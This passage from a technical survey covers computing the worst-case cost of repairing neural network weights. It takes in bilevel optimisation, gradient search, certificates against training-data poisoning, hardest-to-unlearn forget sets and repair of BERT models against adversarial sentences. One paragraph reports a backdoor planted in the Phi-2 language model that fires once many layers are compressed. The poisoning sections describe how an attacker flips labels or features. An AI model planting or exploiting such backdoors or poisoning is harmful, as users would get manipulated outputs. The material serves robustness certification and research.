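up to a negligible term for the required lead. If λ exceeds 1/7, this expression falls without limit as r grows. The best choice is λ = 1/7, where its minimum is 2/7, or about 0.29. The true repair cost is just over 5/7, or 0.71.

The gap comes from how the constraint is written. Label 1 has the required lead exactly when the sum for h1 exceeds both zero and the sum for h2 by at least half that lead. If the constraint is written as these two linear inequalities in the weight change, the dual is exact. Deeper networks rarely have such a simple description, and evaluating their dual function means minimising a non-convex Lagrangian, which can be as hard as the repair problem itself.

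### Handling the remaining products

The merged problem contains products such as λ·x1. McCormick envelopes are a standard way to relax them. Suppose that λ lies between 0 and Λ, and x between l and u. A new variable p replaces the product λx, and four linear inequalities restrict it:

$$l\lambda \le p \le u\lambda, \qquad u\lambda + \Lambda x - \Lambda u \;\le\; p \;\le\; l\lambda + \Lambda x - \Lambda l$$

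Each inequality in the envelope comes from multiplying two quantities that cannot be negative, such as λ and x − l. The true product always satisfies these inequalities, but other values may satisfy them too. With λ between 0 and 1/6 and x1 between 2 and 4, the product at λ = 1/12 and x1 = 3 is 0.25, while the envelope allows anything from 0.17 to 0.33. Halving both ranges cuts the largest possible error to a quarter, which is why solvers split the region and solve the relaxation on each part.

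In the toy box, this relaxation happens to give exactly 1. If we add the constraint x1 ≥ 1 + 2·x2, which removes the corner (2, 1), the true worst case is 2/3, at (3, 1). With Λ = 1/9, the largest value of λ in this region, the relaxation gives 0.73.

This example can also be solved exactly. Multiplying the new inequality by λ gives p1 ≥ λ + 2·p2, where p1 = λ·x1 and p2 = λ·x2. Adding this to the relaxation lowers the bound to 2/3. The general method, the Charnes–Cooper substitution for ratios of linear functions, treats λ and λx as the unknowns and scales every constraint by λ. It extends to ReLU networks, with their biases multiplied by λ, because λ·ReLU(z) = ReLU(λz) when λ ≥ 0. It works for output-layer repair in L∞, where each rival label can be treated separately with one multiplier. If a repair must satisfy several conditions, each with its own multiplier, no single scaling removes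 all the products.

The relaxation enlarges the set of choices, so its maximum is an upper bound on that of the merged problem. If the inner problem is convex, it is also an upper bound on the worst-case repair cost. If the inner problem is non-convex, weak duality can lower the answer and the relaxation can raise it, so the result is an estimate that may be too high or too low, rather than a bound.

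Two-stage robust optimisation leads to the same kind of subproblem. For example, a grid operator decides today which power plants to start, then adjusts their output as cheaply as possible once tomorrow's demand is known. For a fixed decision today, the worst demand is the one that maximises the minimum cost of adjustment. Demand corresponds to the input, and the adjustment corresponds to the weight change. Solution methods commonly handle this subproblem with KKT conditions or duality.

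In many of these problems, the uncertain quantity appears only on the right-hand side of the constraints. This is true of a network's input when the repair may change only the output biases and the input stays within one activation pattern. The minimum of the inner problem is then a convex function of the uncertain quantity, so if that quantity ranges over a box, some corner of the box is a worst case. Binary variables can represent the corners, and products with a binary variable can be written exactly in linear form.

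### Certificates against poisoned training data

Two studies have rewritten nested problems this way for neural networks, although their inner problem is training instead of repair. In data poisoning, the leader is an attacker who alters the training data so that the trained network makes mistakes, and training is the follower's reply. A certificate is a proof that no permitted alteration changes a given prediction.

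Training an ordinary network is a non-convex problem, so its KKT conditions would not give an exact certificate. Gosch and colleagues replace it with a convex problem, as does *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024). Both use the result that an infinitely wide network, trained with a suitable loss, makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM) with a particular kernel, which is a table of similarities between data points. This kernel, called the neural tangent kernel, compares how the network's outputs at two points respond to changes in its weights, averaged over random initial weights.

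Training an SVM gives every labelled example i an influence αᵢ between 0 and a constant C by solving a convex quadratic programme. Setting every αᵢ to C/2 strictly satisfies all the constraints, so Slater's condition holds whatever the attacker does, and the KKT conditions describe training exactly. Two binary variables per example record whether its influence is 0, C or in between.

The limits on αᵢ also solve the big-M problem. Stationarity requires the difference between an example's two multipliers to equal a weighted sum of kernel values Qᵢⱼ, minus 1. That sum is at most C·Σⱼ|Qᵢⱼ| in absolute value, so neither multiplier needs to exceed C·Σⱼ|Qᵢⱼ| + 1. The multipliers appear nowhere else in the problem, so capping them at this value removes no relevant solution. Mei and Zhu had already rewritten the poisoning problem for SVMs as a single-level problem in 2015, but according to both papers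 they solved it only approximately, to generate attacks.

Sabanayagam and colleagues let the attacker flip labels. Because each label is binary, its products with αᵢ can be written exactly in linear form, so the certificate is exact for the SVM. With m labelled examples and two classes, the programme has 3m binary variables. They tested the certificate on graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph from their own features and those of their neighbours. The table shows the computation required on citation networks. Its counts of binary variables are calculated from the paper's formulas and numbers of labelled nodes.

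| Certificate | Labelled nodes | Binary variables | Run time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction, Cora-ML, two classes | 20 | 60 | Seconds to minutes | Under 2 GB |
| One prediction, Citeseer, six classes | 120 | 2,165 | 1 to 30 minutes | Up to 3 GB |
| 50 predictions together, Cora-ML, two classes | 20 | 110 | 4.2 hours on average, rarely up to 3 days | 2.8 GB on average, up to 25 GB |
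| One prediction, Cora-ML, seven classes | 70 | 1,476 | Not solved in reasonable time | – |

Run time depends on more than the number of binary variables. The seven-class problem has fewer than the six-class one, but the exact method could not solve it in reasonable time. Sabanayagam and colleagues attribute this to larger values of C, which were 30 to 40 times those used for Citeseer. The big-M constants grow with C, so weaker bounds in the solver are probably part of the reason.

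A relaxed version, which lets the attacker choose different flips for each class's classifier, took about 20 minutes per node on the seven-class problem, though rare cases took up to six hours. On Citeseer it certified almost as many nodes as the exact method. For one architecture, with one label flipped, the relaxed method certified 34.7 per cent of test nodes as both correct and robust, compared with 35.3 per cent for the exact method.

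These problems are small enough to solve by retraining the SVM for every possible set of flips, since with 20 labels there are only 1,350 ways to flip between one and three of them. The paper describes exhaustive enumeration as infeasible beyond one or two flips, which seems too pessimistic for its two-class datasets. The programme becomes more useful when more flips are allowed or there are more labels. With 120 labels, there are 280,840 ways to choose three nodes, before counting the possible new classes.

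The joint certificate also shows that an attacker is weaker when the same label flips must be used for every test node. On two-class Cora-ML, with a budget of four flips among 20 labels, no predictions were certified when the attacker could choose different flips for each node. With one set of flips for all 50 test nodes, more than 40 per cent of predictions remained certified for the graph networks shown.

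Gosch and colleagues let the attacker change features instead of labels, which makes the kernel values continuous unknowns whose products with αⱼ have no exact linear form. They compute lower and upper bounds on every kernel value and replace each product with a variable that must lie between αⱼ times those bounds. This relaxation lets the kernel values vary independently, although a real change to the features moves many of them together, so it gives the attacker too much freedom. A positive optimum therefore still proves that a prediction is robust, but a negative one may result only from the relaxation, so the certificate is incomplete. Compared with the best attacks found by a gradient method, the certificates were tight for small feature changes and looser for large ones.

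This programme has (m + 1)² + 5m variables, of which 2m are binary. For 20 labelled nodes, 40 of the 541 variables are binary, and for the 80 labelled nodes of the paper's synthetic graphs, 160 of the 6,961 are. The network's width does not affect the programme's size, because the kernel represents a network of infinite width.

Both certificates depend on that infinite-width approximation. For a network whose narrowest layer has w units, the outputs differ from the SVM's by at most a constant times ln(w)/√w, with probability approaching 1 as w grows. Sabanayagam and colleagues acknowledge that the constants in such bounds are unknown, so nobody can compute the error for a particular network. All the reported results are for the infinite-width limit.

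The same substitution would not answer the repair question, which is about one trained network with known weights. A decoupled network, or a linear approximation around the current weights, would keep those weights and make the inner problem convex. The input would still multiply the weight change, as the kernel values multiply the influences in the feature-poisoning problem. Images with only black and white pixels would bring the problem closer to the label-flipping problem, because products with a binary pixel can be written exactly.

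## Gradient-based search for the costliest input

Exact reformulations only work when a few equations can describe the inner problem, which rules out most repairs that change several layers. A gradient search works without a formula for ρ(x), though it may end at a local maximum. It finds a small repair at some starting input, computes the direction in which the required repair grows, and moves the input that way.

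### The slope of the repair cost

Let g(x, δ) be the deficit remaining at input x after the weight change δ, so δ is a valid repair when g(x, δ) ≤ 0. Suppose that the repair has to overcome only one rival label and that the smallest repair, δ*, varies smoothly with x. The smallest repair closes the deficit exactly, so g(x, δ*) = 0, and it satisfies the stationarity condition ∇‖δ*‖ + λ∇_δ g = 0, where λ is the constraint's multiplier.

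When x moves, δ* has to move with it to keep the deficit at zero. Let D be the matrix of derivatives of δ* with respect to x. Differentiating g(x, δ*(x)) = 0 gives ∇ₓg + Dᵀ∇_δ g = 0, and therefore

$$\nabla\rho(x) \;=\; D^\top \nabla\|\delta^*\| \;=\; -\lambda\, D^\top \nabla_\delta\, g \;=\; \lambda\, \nabla_x\, g(x,\delta^*)$$

Computing D would normally require inverting a matrix of second derivatives (a Hessian), but D has dropped out. Economists call results of this kind envelope theorems.

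Both factors come from a single backward pass through the repaired network, which gives the derivatives of the deficit g with respect to the input and the weights. By stationarity, λ is 1 divided by the dual norm of ∇_δ g. When the size of the repair is measured in the L∞ norm, the dual norm is the L1 norm.

The toy network provides a check, with output-layer repair, the L∞ norm and ties accepted. At (4, 1) the hidden values are 2 and 7, and the smallest repair changes all four output weights by 5/9. The remaining deficit is then (8·h2 − 28·h1)/9, which is zero at (4, 1) and has the gradient (−4/3, 16/3) in x. Its derivatives with respect to the four weights have absolute values 2, 7, 2 and 7, which add up to 18, so λ = 1/18. The formula gives

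$$\nabla\rho(4,1) = \tfrac{1}{18}\left(-\tfrac{4}{3},\, \tfrac{16}{3}\right) \approx (-0.074,\; 0.296)$$

Differentiating the closed form (x1 + x2)/(3(x1 − x2)) gives the same numbers. The original deficit, 2(x1 + x2), has gradient (2, 2). A search for the largest deficit would therefore raise x1, while a search for the highest repair cost would lower it. In the box used earlier, the deficit search stays at (4, 1), while the repair-cost search moves along the top edge to the true worst case at (2, 1).

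### A constraint that moves with the input

Danskin's theorem is the standard tool for differentiating an optimal value. If the inner variable ranges over a fixed set and the inner solution is unique, the derivative of the optimal value with respect to x is the derivative of the objective with the inner solution held constant. The theorem does not apply to the repair problem, where x affects the optimal value only by changing the set of valid repairs. Its formula would give zero at every input, because the objective ‖δ‖ does not contain x.

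Goktas and Greenwald's *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* gives a small example of what goes wrong. The leader chooses x between −1 and 1 to minimise x² + y + 1, and the follower then chooses y to maximise it, subject to x + y ≤ 0. The follower's best reply is y = −x, so the leader's true objective is x² − x + 1, which is lowest at x = 1/2. If gradient descent treats y as constant, the derivative is 2x, and steps of size 1 make x alternate between its starting value and the negative of that value. The average of these is 0 rather than 1/2. The derivative of the true objective is 2x − 1, and gradient descent using it with step size 1/2 reaches x = 1/2 in one step.

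A penalty makes Danskin's theorem usable again. Instead of requiring the weight change to close the deficit, one charges for whatever deficit remains:

$$P_\mu(x) = \min_\delta \; \|\delta\| + \tfrac{\mu}{2}\, \max(0,\, g(x,\delta))^2$$

Now δ can take any value, whatever the input. The slope is μ·g·∇ₓg at the minimising δ, where μ·g approximates λ. At (4, 1) with μ = 1, the minimising change has size 0.552 instead of 0.556, and the slope is (−0.073, 0.295), close to the exact slope.

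A full repair incurs no penalty, so P_μ(x) never exceeds ρ(x). The difference matters most at inputs that no permitted change can correct. For example, if label 1 must lead by 0.1 and both hidden units are off, ρ(x) is infinite but P_μ(x) is only 0.005μ. The search therefore ranks such an input below (2, 1) unless μ is above about 200.

One can also keep the constraint exact by moving it into the Lagrangian, ‖δ‖ + λg(x, δ). For convex inner problems that satisfy Slater's condition, *Gradient Descent Ascent in Min-Max Stackelberg Games* describes the result as a three-player game, with the multiplier as the third player. The Lagrangian is maximised over both the multiplier and the input, so the outer search can adjust them together. *A Minimization Approach for Minimax Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions, treating the multiplier as an outer variable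 gives the same first-order solutions as the constrained problem. In the repair problem, the Lagrangian's slope with respect to λ is the remaining deficit, so λ grows until the weight change removes the deficit. *Minimax Problems with Coupled Linear Constraints* (2021) uses Danskin's theorem in the same way, on a Lagrangian whose inner variable ranges over a fixed set.

### The search step by step

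With the envelope formula, the search runs as follows:

1. Choose a starting input x in the region X.
2. Find the smallest repair δ* at x, and evaluate the repaired network to confirm that the deficit is closed.
3. Run a backward pass through the repaired network to get ∇ₓg and λ. If several rival labels tie, take their multipliers from the solver.
4. Add η·λ∇ₓg to x, where η is the step size, and project the result onto X by moving it to the nearest point in the region. In a box, this means clipping each coordinate.
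5. Start the next inner search from δ*, because a slightly different input usually needs a slightly different repair. This is called a warm start.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the cost stops rising, record the best input, and restart from a different one.

Starting from (4, 1) with η = 5, the search moves x1 to 3.63, 3.15, 2.42 and then 2, while clipping keeps x2 at 1. The cost rises from 0.56 to 0.59, 0.64, 0.80 and finally 1.

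Steps 2 to 4 follow one of Goktas and Greenwald's algorithms, with the signs reversed because their leader minimises. They point out that most solvers for convex programmes return the multipliers with the solution, without extra computation. To reach accuracy ε, their algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² outer steps with a good inner solver. If gradient steps also solve the inner problem, the total number of steps is on the order of 1/ε³.

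These rates assume the equivalent of a concave ρ, which even the toy network does not have. *Calm local optimality for couple-constrained minimax problems* (2025) restates the known result that problems whose inner feasible set depends on x can be NP-hard, even when the objective is strongly convex in one variable and strongly concave in the other and the only constraint is a single linear inequality. It also proves that, under regularity conditions on both levels, multipliers exist at "calm" local solutions, which are roughly those where a small change in x moves the inner solution by at most a proportional amount. The multipliers give a stopping test, but an input that passes it may still be far from the worst.

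Restarts reduce this risk. In the earlier example with a third label, searches that start in about 84 per cent of the box end at the lower of two peaks, so a search needs 18 random starts for a 95 per cent chance of reaching the higher one. In a trained network, nobody knows this percentage in advance, so the benefit of a given number of restarts is usually unknown.

A different problem arises at kinks, where two repairs tie for smallest. Near a kink, ρ is the lower of two functions, and a step that raises one may lower the other. For convex value functions, Goktas and Greenwald extend the envelope formula to such points by combining the slopes from all the optimal replies and multipliers. In their experiments on market prices, the method still converged when the functions had kinks, but more slowly.

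### Implicit differentiation, unrolling and penalties

The envelope formula works because both levels have the same objective. If the outer level instead maximised the harm that the smallest repair does to accuracy elsewhere, the slope would depend on how δ* changes with the input, and D would not drop out. General bilevel methods handle this case.

Implicit differentiation obtains D by differentiating the inner problem's optimality conditions and solving the resulting linear system, which has one unknown for each weight that may change. The watermark network's hidden layer has 117,600 weights, so the system's matrix would have almost 14 billion entries. *Implicit Bilevel Optimization* (Alesiani, 2023) avoids forming such matrices by using only their products with vectors, which automatic differentiation provides. The method needs the inner problem's solution but not the steps that led to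 it, so any solver can be used for the inner problem.

Grazzi and colleagues credit such approximations with making bilevel methods practical for millions of variables. They also note that the approach needs a unique inner solution for every x and becomes considerably more complicated when the inner problem has constraints. Both are problems for repair, which always has a constraint and often has more than one L∞ solution. Weights that don't help close the deficit can take any value within the limit.

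Unrolling treats the inner solver's steps as one long computation and differentiates through all of them. Standard backpropagation has to store every step. For SqueezeNet's 727,626 parameters, 1,000 steps would take about 2.9 GB for the weights alone. Unrolling gives the slope of the solver's output, which can differ from the slope of the true minimum if the solver has not converged.

Value-function methods need only first derivatives. They add a penalty for the amount by which the proposed inner solution falls short of the best one. Shen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems*, use the duality gap as this penalty. For output-layer repair, their approach would maximise

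$$r - \kappa\,(r - \lambda d)$$

where r is the size of a proposed repair, λd is the lower bound from a proposed multiplier, and κ is the weight of the penalty. At (4, 1), the smallest repair has no gap and scores 0.56. With κ = 2, an unnecessarily large repair of size 1 scores only 0.11, even with the best multiplier. Any κ above 1 removes the incentive to inflate the repair.

| Method | Extra work per outer step | Memory | Main requirements |
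|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope formula | One backward pass | Does not grow with inner steps | Same objective at both levels, accurate inner solution |
| Implicit differentiation | A linear system in the changeable weights | Does not grow with inner steps | Unique inner solution, second derivatives |
| Unrolling | A backward pass through every inner step | Grows with inner steps | Differentiable solver |
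| Duality-gap penalty | Further first-derivative steps on the weight change and multipliers | Does not grow with inner steps | Convex inner problem, Slater's condition |

Shen and colleagues allow inner problems that are not strongly convex, which may have more than one solution. For convex inner problems with constraints, they prove that their method finds an approximate KKT point with error ε after on the order of 1/ε⁴ gradient evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bounds were 1/ε⁷ for convex inner objectives and 1/ε⁶ for strongly convex ones. The earlier methods, by Lu and Mei, are more general because they also work without Slater's condition. If only random samples of the gradients are available, the new method's bound rises to 1/ε⁹.

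These guarantees cover only part of the repair problem. Output-layer repairs and single-layer repairs of decoupled networks are convex in δ. Slater's condition holds if the repair can change the output biases, since raising the desired label's bias enough always puts that label ahead. But the theorem also requires the constraints to be smooth in x and the multipliers to have an upper bound. ReLU networks are smooth only within one activation pattern, and the bound may not exist, as with the big-M constants. Even when all the conditions hold, a KKT point may be only a local solution.

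Repairing several layers is generally not a convex problem. Shen and colleagues cite methods that assume the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition instead of convexity. Under this condition, every stationary point is a global minimum. Hidden-layer repair violates it even in the toy network.

### When the inner solver fails

An inner solver that stops early or settles in a local minimum can overestimate the repair cost, as 3M-DNN can, and the error varies between inputs. Because the outer search maximises this estimate, it drifts towards inputs whose repair cost is badly overestimated, even if they are easy to repair.

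In this example, a repair may change the toy network's hidden weights, its size is measured in the L∞ norm, and ties are accepted. We fix x1 at 3 and let x2 vary between 1.5 and 4. The smallest possible repair has size 2/7 at x2 = 4. As x2 falls, this size rises to 1/2 at x2 = 3 and then stays constant. At (3, 4), the smallest repair turns h2 off and leaves h1 off. The search starts there, lowers x2, and warm-starts each inner problem from the previous repair.

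Once x2 is below 3, a smaller repair would switch h1 on. But a unit that is off has zero gradient, so a local solver does not find this repair and keeps turning h2 off instead. The size of that change is (6 − x2)/(3 + x2), which is 0.64 at x2 = 2.5 and almost 1 near x2 = 1.5. The search follows this rising estimate and returns an input whose estimated repair is twice as large as necessary.

The envelope formula doesn't prevent this, because when the solver misses the smallest repair, the formula gives the slope of the size of the repair it found instead. Goktas and Greenwald bound the error in the outer slope by a constant times the distance between the solver's solution and the best one, which helps only if that distance is small. Unrolling can increase the error, because its slope includes directions that make the solver perform worse. Large errors are realistic, since the weight changes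 Evans and Tanner found by training were up to nearly four times the minimum.

A solver can also underestimate the weight change needed for a repair if it stops before closing the deficit. Checking the network's output after the change shows whether any deficit remains.

Running the inner solver from several starting points and keeping the smallest valid repair reduces the overestimate. In the toy example, a start with h1 switched on would lead to the repair of size 1/2. At least some of these starts should not depend on the previous repair, because warm starts can carry the same mistake from one input to the next.

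The repair problem for the winning input then needs to be solved again with a stronger solver. For output-layer repair this can be a linear programme, and for one hidden layer a series of verification queries. If the winner's cost falls, some or all of the runners-up need to be solved again too. Suppose three candidates have estimates of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and exact solutions reduce the first two to 0.5 and 0.6. The third cannot cost more than its estimate of 0.4, so the second is the most expensive of the three.

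When no exact method is fast enough, a lower bound on the repair cost shows how much of the estimate is certain. The bound can come from the dual problem, or from Evans and Tanner's Lipschitz bound if the constant is valid for the changed weights. A lower bound for one input is also a lower bound on the worst-case repair cost over the whole region, but it does not rule out a higher repair cost at inputs the search never visited.

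### Searching for the training examples that are hardest to unlearn

*Challenging Forgets* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a related search on image classifiers of realistic size. Machine unlearning changes a trained network to remove the influence of chosen training examples, called the forget set, for instance when someone asks a company to delete their data. Researchers usually test unlearning methods on random forget sets, but Fan and colleagues looked for the set that is hardest to unlearn.

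Let wᵢ be 1 if training example i is in the forget set and 0 otherwise, with the size of the set fixed, and let ℓᵢ(θ) be the network's loss on that example. Their problem is

$$\min_{w} \; \sum_i w_i\, \ell_i(\theta_u(w)) + \gamma\|w\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_u(w) = \operatorname*{argmin}_{\theta} \sum_i (1 - 2w_i)\, \ell_i(\theta)$$

The inner level lowers the loss on the examples to keep and raises it on those to forget. The outer level selects examples whose loss stays low anyway, meaning unlearning has failed on them. The small γ term is there for stability.

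The solver avoids computing how the unlearned weights θᵤ depend on w. Its inner steps use signSGD, which moves every weight up or down by a fixed amount according to the sign of its gradient. A tiny change in w almost never flips a sign, so the derivative of the final weights with respect to w is zero almost everywhere. The slope of the outer objective with respect to wᵢ is then the loss on example i plus 2γwᵢ. The solver takes 20 outer steps, one after every 10 epochs (passes through the data) of unlearning, and each step reduces wᵢ most for the examples with the highest loss. It treats wᵢ as a number between 0 and 1 during the search, then selects the examples with the largest values.

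The derivative is zero because of the step rule. The unlearned weights do depend on the selection, but they change in jumps. There is another justification for ignoring the implicit derivative, which the paper does not give. If the outer level maximised the minimum of the inner objective, the problem would be a max-min problem with a fixed inner set, and Danskin's theorem would apply. Ignoring the implicit derivative would then be exact, given a unique inner solution. The slope would be −2ℓᵢ, which points the same way as the paper's step apart from the γ term.

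Fan and colleagues tested the forget sets by retraining networks from scratch without them. The table gives the percentage of forgotten examples that the retrained ResNet-18 networks misclassified. A low percentage means that the network still classifies the examples as if it had been trained on them.

| Data removed | Random forget set | Forget set found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of CIFAR-10 images | 5.28 | 0.00 |
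| 10% of CIFAR-100 images | 25.06 | 0.13 |
| 10% of Tiny ImageNet images | 36.40 | 0.78 |
| 10% of ImageNet classes (90% of the images in each) | 72.92 | 45.92 |

Retraining is a much stronger method than the short unlearning runs inside the search, so the result is not just a failure of the inner solver. Sets chosen with one architecture were also hard for others. But these results don't prove that the sets are the worst possible, and Fan and colleagues compared them only with random sets. Selecting the examples with the lowest loss in the original network might work nearly as well.

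The CIFAR-10 result also shows that the objective favours redundant examples. A network trained without the forgotten images classifies all of them correctly, so it must have learned what it needed from the remaining data. Its test accuracy was 94.66 per cent, slightly higher than the 94.38 per cent reached after removing a random set. In a dataset of faces where most blond people are women, the search chose a large share of blond women, whose hair colour is easy to predict.

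The choice of forget set also changed how unlearning methods compared. Fan and colleagues averaged each method's difference from retraining over four accuracy and privacy measures. On CIFAR-10, with 10 per cent of the data removed, fine-tuning on the remaining data differed by 2.00 points for random sets and 1.37 for the sets found by the search. For a method that trains the network on random labels for the forgotten examples, the difference grew from 4.38 to 24.88 points.

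The study measures loss after unlearning, not how far the weights moved. An example's loss can stay low because similar examples remain in the training data, even if unlearning changes the weights a lot. To measure something closer to how much repair an input needs, the inner level would have to find the smallest weight change that achieves a stated degree of forgetting, and the outer level would maximise the size of that change. It is unclear whether anyone has since run that version.

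## Cheaper estimates and search heuristics

Each step of the gradient search requires solving a repair problem, which can take much longer than running the network. Faster methods estimate the repair cost from a few passes through the network, learn to predict it, or replace it in the search with a quantity that is easier to compute.

### Deficit divided by sensitivity

Let d be the deficit against one rival label, and let a be the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the wanted score minus the rival's score. A small weight change δ lowers the deficit by about a·δ. By Hölder's inequality, a·δ is at most the dual norm of a times the size of δ, and for every size some δ reaches this limit. If the linear approximation were exact, the repair cost would therefore be

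$$\hat\rho(x) = \frac{d(x)}{\|a(x)\|_*}$$

The denominator measures how sensitive the two scores are to the weights. Computing the estimate takes one forward pass and one backward pass for each rival label.

The estimate is exact if only the output layer may change and only one rival matters, because the scores are linear in the output weights. The gradient contains each hidden value twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For repairs measured in L∞, the denominator is the gradient's dual norm, 2Σh, which gives the formula derived earlier. For L2, the denominator is √2 times the length of the hidden vector, which gives the exact repair size of √2 at (3, 4) in the toy network.

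With several rivals, one can take the largest of the separate estimates. For the output layer, this is exact in L1 and L∞, but it can be too low in L2, because lowering two rivals' scores means changing two sets of weights. Two equally strong rivals require an L2 change about 15 per cent larger than one rival does. A small quadratic programme that includes all the rivals corrects this.

For a hidden layer, the gradient describes only the current activation pattern, so the estimate equals the repair cost in the decoupled network of Sotoudeh and Thakur, which differs from the true cost. If label 1 must lead, the estimate at (3, 4) is 2/7 in the L∞ norm, while the true cost is just over 5/7. At (1, 4) the estimate is infinite, although a repair exists.

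Curvature causes errors when several layers change together. If all eight weights of the toy network may change at (3, 4), the best change of L∞ size r leaves a deficit of

$$(2 - 7r)(2 - 2r) = 4 - 18r + 14r^2$$

The linear estimate ignores the last term and gives 4/18, or 0.22. The true value is 2/7, or 0.29, because lowering h2 also reduces the effect of changing its output weights. In other networks, the ignored term makes the required change smaller than the estimate. If a score is the product of two weights that both equal 1, and must reach 4, the linear estimate is that each weight must rise by 1.5, but a rise of 1 is enough.

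The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound. One can test the suggested weight change by applying it and running the network again. If it doesn't work, one can lengthen it until the deficit closes, here from 0.22 to 0.29. The length of any change that works is an upper bound on the length of the shortest repair, and testing each length takes only a forward pass.

### The estimate on a language model

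Evans and Tanner applied a linearised version of their single-layer formula to Phi-2, a language model, to estimate how much it tolerates low-rank compression, which replaces a weight matrix with a similar one of lower rank. The full rank in their experiments was 2,560. Using the linearised formula, they estimated that compression to about rank 1,900 would leave the outputs unchanged on the validation samples they considered. The Lipschitz bound gave a more conservative estimate of about rank 2,100. Later layers, such as layer 30, were more sensitive than earlier ones.

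The agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the Lipschitz constant comes from the derivatives at the current weights, as it did for ResNet18, both calculations use the same linear approximation. The Lipschitz bound assumes that the weight change moves the scores as efficiently as possible, while the linearised formula uses the efficiency for one particular change in the scores. The bound is therefore the smaller figure by construction, even where the approximation is poor. Evans and Tanner describe the linearised result as a tool for sensitivity analysis, not a certificate.

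The formula is also limited to changes in a single layer. In a separate experiment, Evans and Tanner planted a backdoor in Phi-2 and compressed all the layers of one type at once. At rank 2000, the backdoor worked on 99.5 per cent of the questions containing its trigger, up from 14 per cent at full rank. A threshold estimated for one layer is therefore a poor predictor of what happens when many layers are compressed together.

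Norms alone give an even cruder estimate. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) uses the norms of the weight matrices in later layers to bound how much a change to one layer can shift the gap between two labels' scores. Evans and Tanner call these bounds pessimistic because they assume the worst case in each layer.

### Repairing a transformer with repeated approximations

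Repeating the linear approximation can correct a whole list of inputs. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs two language models, BERT and DistilBERT, for text classification. It changes the layer just before the classifier, a matrix of 768 × 768 weights. In each round, it approximates every input's lead as a linear function of the weight change, then solves a quadratic programme that minimises the squared size of the change plus a penalty for inputs that still fall short. The programme aims for a lead of at least 1 on the inputs to correct and requires a lead of at least 0.3 on a "remain set" of inputs that the network already classifies correctly.

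The method then recomputes the derivatives at the new weights and repeats until every input on the repair list has the required lead. This took four to six rounds in the main tests. Hsu and colleagues allow only changes of rank 2 to keep the programme small.

They repaired sentences that attackers had altered to cause mistakes in two tasks, recognising whether a review was positive or negative (sentiment) and deciding whether one text implied another (entailment).

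| Model and task | Altered sentences corrected | Accuracy on other ordinary inputs | Accuracy on unseen attacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, sentiment | 108 of 108 | 91.4% | 22.3%, 69.0% |
| BERT, sentiment | 105 of 105 | 92.7% | 23.2%, 64.7% |
| DistilBERT, entailment | 47 of 47 | 83.8% | 37.4%, 44.1% |
| BERT, entailment | 50 of 50 | 86.2% | 39.3%, 47.9% |

The third column includes only ordinary inputs that the model classified correctly just before the repair, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. Accuracy fell much further without the remain set, to about 1 per cent on ordinary reviews, even though the programme still penalised large weight changes.

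WARP gives three guarantees of different strengths. The corrected inputs are certain to have the required lead, because the method checks them on the actual network before it stops. For the remain set, the lead is guaranteed only to the accuracy of the linear approximation. On the sentiment task, 798 of 800 remain inputs kept the required lead for DistilBERT and 786 of 800 for BERT, and the rest fell slightly short but kept the right label. The third guarantee gives a distance within which the label cannot change, but it covers changes to the vector entering the repaired layer, not changes to the text.

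None of these guarantees implies that the weight change is the smallest possible. For a single input, the size of the change would be an upper bound on the smallest change needed to repair it from the method's starting weights. These differ slightly from the original weights because Hsu and colleagues first fine-tune the repaired layer and the classifier to make the scores more sensitive.

They measure this sensitivity with a number, κ. With two labels, the linear estimate in the L2 norm, restricted to the permitted changes, has κ times the length of the vector entering the layer as its denominator. Before fine-tuning on the sentiment task, κ was 5.43 for DistilBERT and 0.58 for BERT. BERT needed larger weight changes, as the estimate predicts when deficits and vector lengths are similar.

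### Turning weight changes into input changes

The first layer of a network uses the input x only through the product Wx, so a repair that changes the weights W can have the same effect as changing x. *Efficient Adversarial Input Generation via Neural Net Patching* (Khan, Madhukar and Sharma, 2022) uses this to construct adversarial inputs.

Their example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers. At (0.5, 0.5), the first label wins by −5 to −6.5. Changing two first-layer weights from 1 and 2 to −0.75 and 0.875 makes the first hidden layer output (0.125, 0), and the second label then wins. To get the same hidden values from the original weights, they solve two linear equations:

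$$x_1 + x_2 = \tfrac18, \qquad -x_1 + 2x_2 = 0$$

The solution is the input (1/12, 1/24), which the original network gives the second label. The second equation can be relaxed to an inequality because the ReLU turns any negative sum into zero.

Finding a first-layer change directly is difficult in a deep network, so Khan and colleagues' tool, AIGENT, first finds a change to a middle layer and records the next layer's resulting values. It discards everything after that layer, makes those values the new target and repeats the process until it reaches the first layer. On fully connected networks with 5 to 10 hidden layers, it found adversarial versions of 72 per cent of MNIST images under strict limits and 91.4 per cent under looser ones. It altered at most 24 of the 784 pixels but changed some of them a lot. AIGENT fixes in advance which units are on, so it can miss solutions that need a different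 activation pattern.

The conversion also works in the opposite direction, which is more useful for estimating repair costs. Suppose the network gives the wanted label to x + u. Adding

$$\Delta W = \frac{(Wu)\,x^\top}{\|x\|_2^2}$$

to the first layer makes the changed network treat x exactly as the original network treats x + u. The L2 size of this change is ‖Wu‖/‖x‖, so an attack that moves x towards the right label gives an upper bound on its repair cost whenever first-layer weights may change. Khan and colleagues do not use this bound. In the toy network, moving (3, 4) to (2, 4) produces a tie and gives a bound of √5/5, or 0.45. The exact L2 cost of a hidden-layer repair is 0.4.

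An input that needs a large weight change to repair must therefore be far from every input with the wanted label, unless x is small or W greatly amplifies the difference between inputs. *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) bounds how much a label's lead can change when the input and one layer's weights change at the same time.

### Maximising the loss instead

The most common way to search for bad inputs is to maximise the network's loss with projected gradient descent. The steps are like those of the gradient search, but they follow the slope of the loss instead of the repair cost. Existing attack software can do this without changes, but this method optimises only the numerator of the repair estimate.

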